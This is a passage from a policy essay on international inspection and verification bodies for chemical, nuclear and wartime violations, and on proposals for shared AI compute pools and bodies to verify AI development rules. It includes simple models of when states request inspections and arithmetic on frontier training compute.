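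The OPCW has also prepared for challenge inspections. In 2003, members asked its staff to stay ready for one and to report any problems, and the staff were still reporting in July 2025, in OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). But the staff can't start a challenge inspection themselves, however strong their suspicions.

Governments that suspected violations have used milder procedures. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan, through the council, to explain allegations that chemical weapons had been used in its civil war. Ukraine has invited OPCW experts three times to identify chemicals from the battlefield. Each time, two laboratories found CS, a riot-control agent that the convention bans as a weapon of war. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) stresses that Ukraine asked the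 experts only to identify the substance, so their findings did not establish who had used it.

In February 2026, five European governments told the OPCW that their own investigations had shown that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. The director-general's account of their letter mentions no request for an inspection in Russia.

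### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It carried out 2,262 inspections between July 2021 and June 2022, according to the research project Hiroshima for Peace. *The IAEA Safeguards System Moves into the 21st Century* (Goldschmidt, 1999) gives a similar figure, just over 2,200, for 1999, when Goldschmidt ran the agency's inspections.

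The IAEA can call for a special inspection if routine work leaves serious doubts. Its director general makes the demand, so no government has to publicly accuse another. Even so, the two cases specialists usually cite are both from the early 1990s.

In April 1992, Romania's new authorities discovered that scientists under the former regime had done small-scale research on reprocessing nuclear fuel, and they asked for a special inspection, according to a letter from the IAEA's director general in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992). The government had little to lose because it was exposing its predecessors.

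North Korea declared its nuclear material in May 1992. Inspectors soon found that the plutonium on its list did not match the waste they had analysed, and it seemed to have made more than it admitted. According to the IAEA's history of the case, North Korea refused access to two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste. The agency tried to settle the matter through talks. An IAEA report to its members records that, at a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November, officials told North Korea's atomic energy minister that they needed samples from the underground level of one building.

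The talks failed, and in February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect, according to the anti-nuclear network WISE International. The inspectors never got the access they had demanded to the two sites, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

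The IAEA's governing board had already been wary of special inspections. In 1992 it affirmed the agency's right to carry them out but decided that they should happen "in rare occasions only", according to the Washington Institute, a US think tank. Some governments thought inspectors should verify declarations and not go on "fishing expeditions", according to the IAEA Bulletin (1997). They were also uneasy about the agency using foreign intelligence. Even an agency that can call for an inspection on its own authority gets many of its leads from governments. In 1993, for example, the board looked at American satellite photographs of the North Korean sites.

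The IAEA has since gained a power that is less intrusive than a special inspection and that it uses much more often. Under an additional agreement that most members have accepted, inspectors can visit undeclared buildings at about a day's notice, without alleging that anyone has broken a rule. Hiroshima for Peace counts 140 such visits in the year to June 2022. The visits reach some places that routine inspectors would miss, and governments can agree to them without looking guilty.

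### Nuclear tests and the laws of war

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that pick up shock waves, sound and radioactive particles. It has certified 307 of a planned 337 stations and laboratories, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. Its head, Robert Floyd, says the network can detect explosions as small as 500 tons of TNT, NBC Namibia reports. That is about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

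The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force. All 44 listed countries must ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can request an on-site inspection, so by the earlier test this power is "unable to act". The CTBTO, the treaty's organization, scheduled a large practice inspection in Namibia for October and November 2026, the first of its kind since 2014 (CTBTO 2026). Even if the treaty took effect, a country requesting an inspection would need 30 of 51 council votes, a much harder condition than the OPCW's.

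The sensors can operate in the meantime partly because they do not single out any country. They pick up earthquakes and mining blasts as well as bombs, and every participating government can see the same data.

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC) has fifteen experts who investigate alleged violations of the laws of war, but it carries out no routine inspections. It was established in 1991 and conducted its first investigation in 2017. The diplomats who designed it in the 1970s disagreed about whether enquiries should be compulsory. Their compromise allows a formal enquiry only between states that have accepted the commission's authority, or with the consent of everyone concerned. According to the IHFFC, 78 of the 175 eligible states have accepted its authority. Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019.

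*Fact-Finding in International Law* (Braverman, 2026) reports that many commissioners think the IHFFC's strict rules were intended to keep it from ever operating. Some of its founders apparently wanted it idle from the start, which is a more direct version of the split between founders and operators at the CRA. The rules had that effect in 2015, when the commission offered to investigate an American aircraft's attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, but could not get the necessary consent (ICRC, *The Independent Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*, 2018).

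The commission has investigated twice, both times by avoiding those rules. In April 2017 an explosion in eastern Ukraine killed a paramedic on a patrol of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and the OSCE asked the commission to investigate. The commission classed the job as "good offices", informal help that it believes does not require every party's consent. Its team concluded that the explosion had not targeted the patrol (OSCE 2017). Austria, which chaired the OSCE that year, says in *Support of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC)* (International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent) that it suggested the commission partly to get it activated. In April 2024, after an Israeli attack in Gaza killed seven aid workers, the commission itself offered its good offices to the governments of the victims' countries. Poland, which had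 lost a citizen, accepted within days, and the commission investigated and reported to the Polish government.

The commission has therefore not used its formal power of enquiry in 35 years. Braverman welcomes the informal route but warns that hostile governments could challenge it, because the commission's rules describe good offices as something the commission may offer after an enquiry.

There were plenty of events to investigate, but governments that wanted an inquiry could usually turn to another body. Braverman counts 79 investigations that United Nations bodies have authorised since 1963, only five of them with the express consent of the country concerned.

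### What an accuser has to gain and lose

Most of these powers need someone to make an accusation, and that can be costly. Let *p* be the chance that an inspection confirms the charge, and *B* the accuser's gain if it does. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser loses *L*, because it has embarrassed itself and helped to clear its opponent. Whatever they find, it also pays *C*, the cost of revealing its sources and inviting retaliation. Asking is worthwhile only if

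*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *C* > 0, or *p* > (*L* + *C*) / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose *B* is 10, *L* is 6 and *C* is 3. The threshold is then 9/16, or about 0.56, so the accuser needs to think that the inspection is more likely than not to succeed. These numbers are invented and more precise than any a foreign ministry would use. If the accuser could reduce *C* to 1, for instance by relying on commercial satellite pictures, the threshold would fall to about 0.44.

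*p* depends on both whether the charge is true and whether inspectors will find the evidence, so being sure of the charge isn't enough. An accuser that is 90 percent certain its neighbour has a secret laboratory needs inspectors to have at least a 62.5 percent chance of finding proof if the laboratory exists. A small laboratory might be empty by the time inspectors arrive.

Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW of 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the new Syrian authorities to leave the cylinders in place and postponed its visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

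Being wrong can also have serious consequences. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The United States negotiated for months to get a team in, and the team found empty tunnels when it visited in May 1999. The suspicion may have been reasonable, but officials who raised another one would have had to explain why it wouldn't also turn out to be wrong.

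North Korea's response in 1993 shows how large *C* can be, since the demand for an inspection nearly drove it out of the treaty. The response also shows that *B* may be small. North Korea's refusal made it look guilty, but nobody had an acceptable way to force it to comply. If *B* were only 3, with *L* and *C* unchanged, the threshold would rise to 1 and the accuser would never ask for an inspection.

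An accuser may also have a better use for its evidence. It can publish its intelligence, impose sanctions, confront the other government privately or, in the extreme case, attack. If the best of these outside options is worth *A*, a challenge inspection has to do better than *A* instead of merely better than nothing, and the condition becomes

*p* > (*L* + *C* + *A*) / (*B* + *L*).

In the example, an alternative worth 2 raises the threshold from 0.56 to about 0.69. If the alternative is worth 7 or more, the accuser would not ask even if it were certain of success.

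Syria is probably the clearest case of members bypassing the challenge inspection. After a chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. The legal argument has some force. But OPCW inspectors had visited one of the sites, the Barzah research centre, in 2017 and found no violation, so the three governments had reason to doubt that another visit would support them. Members had already given the OPCW special mandates to check Syria's declaration and investigate attacks, so a challenge inspection may have seemed to add little.

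The threshold for using a strong power can also fall. The OSCE's Moscow Mechanism, created in 1991, lets a group of ten member states send experts to report on another member's human rights record without its consent. Members rarely used it for three decades, but have triggered it six times since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Bílková and Šteinerte, who served on four of the missions. IWPR's *The Moscow Mechanism* counts five uses over alleged Russian crimes.

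This revival fits the model fairly well. Relations with Russia were already so bad that offending it did little further damage, dozens of governments shared the blame for accusing it, and the experts could interview witnesses elsewhere if Russia kept them out. Benedek adds that governments lacked other quick ways to investigate, which means *A* was low in the model. A power can therefore be worth having even if it goes unused for thirty years, provided that its rules let members use it when circumstances change.

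### Whether an unused power deters

Defenders of the challenge inspection can reply that it works by deterring cheating. If every government expects its neighbours to request an inspection, none will build a secret weapons plant and nobody will need to make a request. A record of no inspections fits this explanation equally well, and the argument is similar to the insurance objection about the CMIM.

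The reply requires potential cheaters to believe that someone would ask. Let *r* be the chance that a violation leads to a challenge inspection, *s* the chance that inspectors then find proof, *F* the cost to the cheater of exposure and *G* its gain from cheating. The threat deters if

*rsF* > *G*.

If *G* is 2, *F* is 20 and *s* is 0.5, then *r* has to exceed 0.2. There may have been few violations to challenge, so the lack of requests over 29 years does not by itself show that *r* is lower than 0.2. The relevant evidence is how members responded to the violations that did occur.

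Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and left much of its programme off its declaration, which the OPCW says was deliberate. OPCW investigators also found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chemical cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. The possibility of a challenge inspection did not prevent any of this, and members did not request one even when they had strong suspicions. Syria might have hidden more without that possibility, but that claim would need evidence.

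Such evidence may exist in the 34 sealed boxes of documents from the old programme, more than 50,000 pages, that the Syrian authorities gave the OPCW in January 2026. The papers would support the deterrence argument if they show officials moving work, cancelling it or declaring a site because they feared a challenge inspection. Long discussions of air strikes and sanctions with no mention of inspections would count against the argument.

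Records from other countries could help too. They might show that a government closed or declared a doubtful plant shortly before the convention took effect, or gave a neighbour access after it privately threatened to request an inspection. Comparing treaties would give weaker evidence, because governments that accept intrusive inspections are probably less inclined to cheat anyway.

Deterrence can also undermine itself. If the threat of inspection works, violations become rare and each new suspicion is more likely to be mistaken, so accusers are less willing to request an inspection. Potential cheaters may eventually notice this reluctance and become bolder. Routine inspections avoid the problem because they take place whether or not anyone is suspicious.

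### How far the comparison with lenders goes

A country considering a challenge inspection has some of the same worries as a country considering a CMIM loan. The request itself would reveal something, and the response is hard to predict when no one has asked before. Inspectors and lenders also depend on information that governments like to keep private, such as the contents of a warehouse or the true size of a central bank's reserves. Regular dealings help in both cases, because officials get to know each other and a request looks less dramatic.

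A borrower that asks for money has a reason to open its books, and a lender can refuse to pay until it does. An inspected state usually hasn't asked for help and gets nothing comparable for letting inspectors in, so the inspection body has to rely on the state's legal duty to cooperate and its fear of looking guilty. Easier terms may therefore attract more borrowers to a fund, but easier terms for an inspected state, such as longer notice or more freedom to cover things up, would make a challenge inspection less useful to the accuser.

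States do invite inspectors when they expect the findings to count against someone else. Romania's government exposed the regime it had replaced, and Ukraine wants evidence about chemicals used in Russia's war against it. Syria's new government has let the OPCW into sites it could not reach under Assad. In June 2026 the government added undeclared munitions and storage sites to the country's declaration, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), though 19 of the 26 issues OPCW staff raised were still open at the end of that month. A state in this position behaves much more like a borrower, because it has asked for help and wants the visit to go well.

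Bypassing an inspection body also affects the other members differently from bypassing a financing body. South Korea got the dollars it needed by borrowing from the Federal Reserve in 2008, and its neighbours were probably better off too. But if a government acts on its own intelligence without asking for an inspection, the other members have to take its word for what was in the building.

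## A proposed body to share frontier AI compute

A body that shared AI chips would find users more easily than the CMIM has found borrowers. A government can ask for computing time without accusing a neighbour or admitting to a crisis, and researchers need chips all year round, with most wanting more than they have. It is much less clear that the body would have enough chips to affect frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, and several of the proposals do not aim to do so.

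### The proposals in late 2026

In September 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving every country some minimum ability to use and adapt AI. Governments then asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, for ways to finance it, and the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* lists that task as completed. His report, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), suggests starting with 1 to 3 billion dollars. The fund would make grants for training, data and national planning as well as compute, beginning with countries that have unreliable electricity and hardly any AI specialists.

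Guterres named 3 billion dollars as the target for the fund at a summit in New Delhi in February, according to UN Geneva (2026). He was still calling for the fund in September, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). Participants at a summit in Barbados on 23 November proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that these pools would provide a "basic level" of computing power.

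Other plans borrow the name of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but have little in common. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen invoked CERN in February 2025 when she announced public-private "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Companies and foundations also pledge chips, models and data to researchers through a Commission scheme called RAISE. Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Mistral were among the first to pledge, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

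*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most ambitious design. The consortium would run the only laboratory in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban large training runs everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same laboratory with a global cap on compute.

Some proposals are for middle powers, countries with money and expertise but far less compute than the United States or China. One is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Martinet, Abecassis and a large group of colleagues that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's smaller plan, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), is for these countries to share testing facilities and strengthen safety research together.

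| Proposal | Who would contribute | Who would draw | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | Governments, foundations and companies, all voluntarily | The least-equipped countries | A committee of donors, UN agencies and others, including recipients |
| Regional chip pools | Governments, businesses and philanthropies | Countries without basic compute | Not announced |
| RAISE | Companies and foundations | Researchers in Europe | Each contributor chooses its pledge |
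| MAGIC | Member states, with no formula for their shares | The laboratory, and perhaps outside users | No voting rule |
| Shared testing facilities | Middle powers | Their safety researchers | Not specified |

China has made the most progress in founding an organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. That could include compute, but it is not a promise to supply chips. The BRICS leaders called for fairer access to AI in a July 2025 statement on AI governance, but they did not set up a compute pool either.

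### Who lacks compute, and for what

The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, according to figures Tanner and colleagues take from the UN's scientific panel on AI. If all other countries pooled their share, they would have about a tenth of the total. Much of that tenth belongs to companies that bought it for their own use.

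A country with a small share of compute does not necessarily need to use a shared pool, though. Thailand's reserves are far smaller than China's, and it has still managed without its neighbours' dollars. By the test applied to the CMIM, a country needs shared compute if it has work that requires chips and cannot get enough of them.

There is a fairly convincing need for modest amounts of compute. Governments were the only group of participants to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue on AI in July. But other resources may be scarcer than chips. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of a November 2026 paper by the UN panel, says that specialised tools have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture, and that training frontier models is only one route to AI capacity. It also reports that many systems perform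 much worse in underrepresented languages. A ministry of health with that problem might benefit more from a good test set written by native speakers than from another thousand chips.

Some countries would also struggle to apply. In 2024, 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to the United Nations report. An AI fund could also offer help that doesn't fit the need, such as chips for a government with nobody to run them, just as a CMIM loan did not suit Laos's problem.

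Far fewer countries need frontier compute. A government might want to train a frontier model because it fears losing access to American or Chinese ones. The fear is reasonable, but most governments are unlikely to spend billions to guard against it.

### What a member could use instead

Anyone with money can rent chips from a cloud company. At an assumed price of 2.50 dollars per chip per hour, a university could use 100 chips for a month for 180,000 dollars. It could start quickly, without needing another government's agreement. A shared pool that charged the same price and took six months to review an application would lose most customers who could pay.

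National clusters would also compete with the proposed body. India, for example, has assembled tens of thousands of chips from private suppliers and subsidises their use by its own researchers and start-ups. Countries like India would be valuable contributors to a shared pool but would have the least reason to draw on it, like Japan and China in the CMIM.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the need further because somebody else has already paid to train them. Adapting one takes a tiny fraction of the compute. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word). Adapting a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes

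6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

A poor country could do a lot with 300 chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they can finish a job of about 4 × 10²⁰ operations in about an hour.

All these alternatives depend on suppliers that could withdraw them. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, who co-wrote the summit briefing, argued in July that a US embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly damaged the US government's hopes of exporting American AI. A developer can also stop publishing the weights of its new models, though it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. Shared compute would be most valuable as protection against such a cutoff, provided the same government could not also cut off the supply of chips.

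### The supplier's terms

American companies design most of the advanced chips such a pool would buy, and the United States controls their export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries to about 50,000 advanced chips each over about two years, unless they qualified for more. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply. A government planning a five-year project could not have relied on either decision.

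A shared data centre makes export licensing harder. An exporting government can investigate a single buyer, but members' researchers would log in from many countries, and Washington might object to some of these users. Washington could let the body buy chips on condition that it exclude certain users, keep records of what everyone runs, or put the machines in a country Washington trusts. Chinese chips would avoid these conditions but make the members dependent on Beijing instead.

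The CRA depends on the IMF in a similar way, but its members at least have votes in the IMF. A compute body may have no say in a supplier's licensing decisions. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) ask the G7 for enforceable guarantees of access to compute, data, models and platforms. A G7 guarantee could be worth more than a new fund because the G7 includes the United States, but it is hard to imagine Washington accepting a guarantee that another country could enforce against it.

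Safety conditions are better justified, because a contributor may want to know that nobody will use its chips to build a cyberweapon, just as a lender wants to know that the borrower will repay. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a "compute bank" as an optional addition to their proposed laboratory. Outsiders could use it remotely while its operators monitored their activity. A university studying crops could accept that monitoring, but a government that wanted compute for its intelligence service would go elsewhere, and most of the other members would not object.

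### How many chips a frontier run takes

Let *C* be the number of operations in a training run, *N* the number of chips, and *s* the operations that each chip sustains per second. Since a day has 86,400 seconds, the run takes

*C* / (*N* × *s* × 86,400) days.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip sustained *s* = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip, the run would take about 14.5 million chip-days. That is about 145 days on 100,000 chips, or about four years on 10,000.

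The calculation assumes that a fast network connects all the chips and that they do nothing else. Chips split among regional pools provide less training capacity than the same number on one fast network, because training requires them to exchange data constantly.

Runs have probably grown since then. Developers rarely publish the figures, but Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a run in late 2026 would be six to nine times as large as Grok 4's. The table uses the low end, 3 × 10²⁷. This extrapolation could be too high, because new models do not always take more compute to train than earlier ones. For instance, Epoch AI thought GPT-5 probably took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

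| Pool | Chips | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ | Time for 3 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country's share of a global fund | 300 | 132 years | 790 years |
| A small international cluster | 10,000 | 4 years | 24 years |
| JUPITER, Europe's largest public supercomputer | 24,000 | 20 months | 10 years |
| A global fund that spent 3 billion dollars on chips alone | 60,000 | 8 months | 4 years |
| One planned European gigafactory | 100,000 | 5 months | 2.4 years |

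Newer chips are faster. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, all the times in the table would fall by 60 percent, and a gigafactory would take just under a year to complete the larger run.

The fund's rows assume that each chip costs 50,000 dollars installed, including its share of the network and building. Spending the whole 3 billion on chips would leave nothing for electricity, staff, or the fund's other purposes, which are training and data. A more plausible fund would spend perhaps a quarter on chips, which would buy 15,000, or 300 for each of fifty countries. Renting would not help much either, because the smaller run alone would cost about 870 million dollars at 2.50 dollars an hour per chip.

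A frontier developer also needs far more compute than its final training run uses. It has to test ideas, train smaller models, discard failures and then serve its users. A pool with only enough chips for one final run would have none left for the experiments researchers need to decide what to train.

The same arithmetic is a problem for MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning runs above 10²⁴ operations outside the consortium, but 10,000 chips could reach that threshold in less than three days. If the consortium kept the threshold and also gave members national clusters of that size, it would have to monitor their use closely.

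### Pledged chips and working chips

An announcement of 10,000 chips may come long before researchers can use any of them. A government has to fund the purchase, the manufacturer has to deliver the chips, and the host has to provide a building, cooling and a large supply of electricity. The countries that the UN fund would prioritize often lack the electricity. The United Nations report suggests a small amount of local compute for these countries, supplemented by cloud services, which seems sensible.

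The report also gives reasons to distrust headline totals. A summit on AI in Africa resolved in 2025 to create a 60 billion dollar fund, and the European Union launched a 200 billion euro investment plan. The report singles out neither plan, but it warns that several announcements in this field did not clearly identify their funding sources. Smaller schemes can be vague too. According to AI for Good (2026), a new lab run by the UN's telecommunications agency promises compute to developing countries and builds on work in ten pilot countries. But its launch announcement does not specify a number of chips.

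Late delivery does more harm to a compute-sharing body than to a reserve fund. A dollar that arrives three years late still pays a dollar of debt. But if the compute a dollar can buy grows by 30 percent a year, a chip delivered three years late is worth 1/1.3³, or about 46 percent, of what it would have been worth on time. Members should therefore promise a quantity of computing time by a set date and publish how much users received.

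Borrowing against future pledges has the opposite problem. The UN report describes how the vaccine alliance Gavi benefits from bonds that donors repay over 10 to 20 years, and suggests similar bonds for data centres. The Internet Governance Forum's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025) also used Gavi as a model for a proposed alliance to share computing power. Vaccinating a child has lifelong benefits, but a chip may be obsolete within about five years, so donors could still be paying for machines long after they were scrapped. Such bonds make more sense for a data centre's building and power lines.

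The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a voluntary trust fund or a credit mechanism to go with regional hubs and shared compute. Credits that users could spend with several cloud companies would avoid most of the construction delay, but members would have no machines of their own if the suppliers cut them off.

### Who can say yes

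The UN fund's approval process would be fairly ordinary. Independent experts would assess each proposal, and a steering committee that includes some recipients would decide. Recipients would not have to repay the grants. The best comparison is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which also relies on independent reviewers and has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. A grant fund for compute would probably attract many applicants, so its main difficulty would be raising money from donors.

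A pool that owned advanced chips would face more vetoes. The exporting government's licence might forbid a project that the pool's committee had approved, or the country hosting the data centre might bar certain foreigners from using it. A member would have to check all these permissions in advance, and a single refusal would be enough to make it go back to using cloud services.

MAGIC would require even more trust. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that admitting everyone could conflict with keeping research secure, so they suggest that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced work. Most members would give up their own frontier development immediately, then wait for a laboratory whose work they could not take part in to share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues say these should reach members equitably but give no rule for dividing them. A country with a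 strong AI industry would want that rule in writing before it stopped any of its own development.

The ban would remove the outside option, which no reserve fund has done. It would also make the consortium depend on the United States and China, where most of the compute is. If either refused to join, the other would be unlikely to stop training models, and middle powers would give up a right that the strongest countries kept.

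### Why chips are unlike reserves

The CMIM's lenders lose little when their promised dollars go unused, because the money stays at home and earns interest. An idle computing cluster, however, earns nothing and loses value. If a cluster of 10,000 chips costs 500 million dollars and lasts five years, it loses about 274,000 dollars in value every day. Its managers would have to explain to the members who paid for it why it was idle, so they would have a strong reason to find users.

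Users would also return regularly, giving a compute pool steady business like the New Development Bank's. Staff would learn which applicants used their computing time well, and applicants would learn which kinds of request succeed. A country could contribute chips and use the pool on the same day, whereas a country that borrows from a reserve fund has to stop lending. Asking for computing time also wouldn't lead investors to sell a country's currency, as asking for a reserve fund loan might.

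Contributors to a compute pool would worry mainly about misuse, whereas contributors to a reserve fund worry mainly about default. Once someone has used the chips to train a model, the pool can't take back the computing time, and the user may be able to leave with a copy of the model. A good compute pool could also be short of capacity every week, while a reserve fund is under the most strain when a crisis hits many members at once.

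### CERN and Europe's supercomputers

Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954, and it now has about twice as many members. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the council. Scientific committees review proposed experiments. CERN's Large Hadron Collider began running in 2008 and is still the most powerful particle collider. Physicists can't rent a better one from a company, so CERN has hardly any competition for its users.

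AI clusters lack both of these advantages, since cloud companies rent out similar chips and the machines age quickly. CERN is also nearly the opposite of MAGIC, the laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues propose. They cite CERN as a precedent for concentrating a technology in one place, but CERN's physicists publish their results, while MAGIC would be cut off from the internet and its scientists could go to prison for disclosing secrets.

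The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which the EU set up in 2018 with a group of European countries, is a closer match. It helps pay for supercomputers that national centres run. The EU receives a share of each machine's time that reflects its contribution, up to half on the largest early systems, and the host country or consortium gets the rest. For example, EuroHPC awards half the time on LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland, to researchers across Europe, and the countries in the LUMI consortium divide the other half according to what they paid. A contributing government therefore knows its minimum share and doesn't have to win a vote to use it.

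Researchers compete for EuroHPC's half by submitting proposals, and outside experts review those for the largest awards. Smaller requests are handled faster. Under rules for AI companies introduced in 2025, a start-up asking for up to 5,000 chip-hours could expect an answer in about two working days, and one asking for up to 50,000 in about four. The CMIM's members allow themselves two weeks for a loan, though a mistake in lending would cost more than one in allocating computing time.

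Big public supercomputers commonly run at 80 or 90 percent of capacity, and scientists applying for large EuroHPC awards routinely ask for more time than it has available. Heavy use and high demand don't prove that the work is valuable, because free computing time attracts weak projects as well as strong ones. Still, the sharp contrast with sixteen years of zero loans suggests that governments can share an expensive resource across borders when members have a fixed share, users need it regularly, and staff can approve small requests without a meeting of ministers.

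LUMI also shows how quickly a shared supercomputer falls behind. It was the world's third-fastest when it entered the standard ranking in June 2022 and ninth by June 2025. The ranking leaves out many large private AI clusters, so LUMI's real position had probably fallen further.

### A busy pool can be irrelevant at the frontier

In 2024, four European start-ups beat dozens of applicants to win a total of 8 million chip-hours on EuroHPC machines. Tilde, a Latvian company, made good use of its 2 million hours on LUMI by training a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages, including small ones that commercial models serve poorly. But 2 million chip-hours is about 83,000 chip-days, or 0.6 percent of the smaller frontier run above, even counting LUMI's older chips as equal to H100s.

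So a pool needs two measures. The first is the share of its available chip-hours that people use. The second is the most compute it gives to any one project, as a percentage of the compute in a frontier run. Suppose JUPITER's largest allocation gave one team 5 percent of its 24,000 chips for a year. The team would receive 438,000 chip-days, or around 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 3 percent of the 5 × 10²⁶ run and somewhat less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. JUPITER would score about 3 percent on the second measure even if people used 90 percent of its chip-hours.

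Without new chips, the second score would also fall fast. If frontier runs grew fourfold a year, it would drop from 3 percent to 0.75 percent after one year and to less than 0.2 percent after two. Even if new chips provided 30 percent more compute per dollar each year, the budget would have to roughly triple annually to keep pace, and treaty bodies' budgets don't grow that fast.

An allocation committee would make the problem worse. To train a frontier model, it would have to give one team nearly all the chips for months and turn away hundreds of other projects, many of them from governments that had helped pay. Most committees would instead divide the computing time among many projects, which would be the right choice for most scientific purposes. Members that wanted a frontier model would do better to fund a separate laboratory with its own chips and a single purpose, and accept that it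 might fail.

Testing models is a more realistic way for a modest pool of compute to matter at the frontier. Examining a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so the shared facilities that LaForge and Orr propose could be useful with a few thousand chips. But the facilities would need developers to share their models. LaForge and Orr suggest making access to the middle powers' combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits, which would give developers a reason to do so.

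## A proposed body to verify rules on AI development

A verification body would require much more than a shared testing centre, which could work if developers lent it their models. The verification body's staff would enter data centres, read records that companies treat as trade secrets, and tell other governments whether a member had complied with the rules. No such body exists for AI, and no international agreement yet limits how large or capable a model may be, so proposals have to include both the rules and a way to verify them.

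### What inspectors would check

Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues describe four possible bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). One, an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The other three would build scientific agreement, spread access to the technology and run joint safety research. Ho and colleagues warned that AI changes too fast for standards to keep up easily, and that some countries might see little reason to join.

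Later that year, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager and a partly different group proposed inspecting governments instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an international organisation would certify that the regulation met a common standard, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation regulators. International inspectors would seldom need to enter a laboratory, but the system would work only as well as the national regulators did. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, which would give countries a commercial reason to join.

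Most of the proposed rules concern large training runs, the location of chips, or safety tests that developers must run before releasing a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley that believes superintelligent AI could kill everyone, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared facility. A small laboratory could therefore keep a few chips of its own, but at the assumed computing speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the ban.

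*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a milder rule as an example, under which a developer could release a powerful model widely only after someone had evaluated its risks to international security and judged them manageable. The paper also covers only AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. A body that monitors every cluster of 17 chips would have far more sites to inspect.

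### Methods that exist and methods that don't yet

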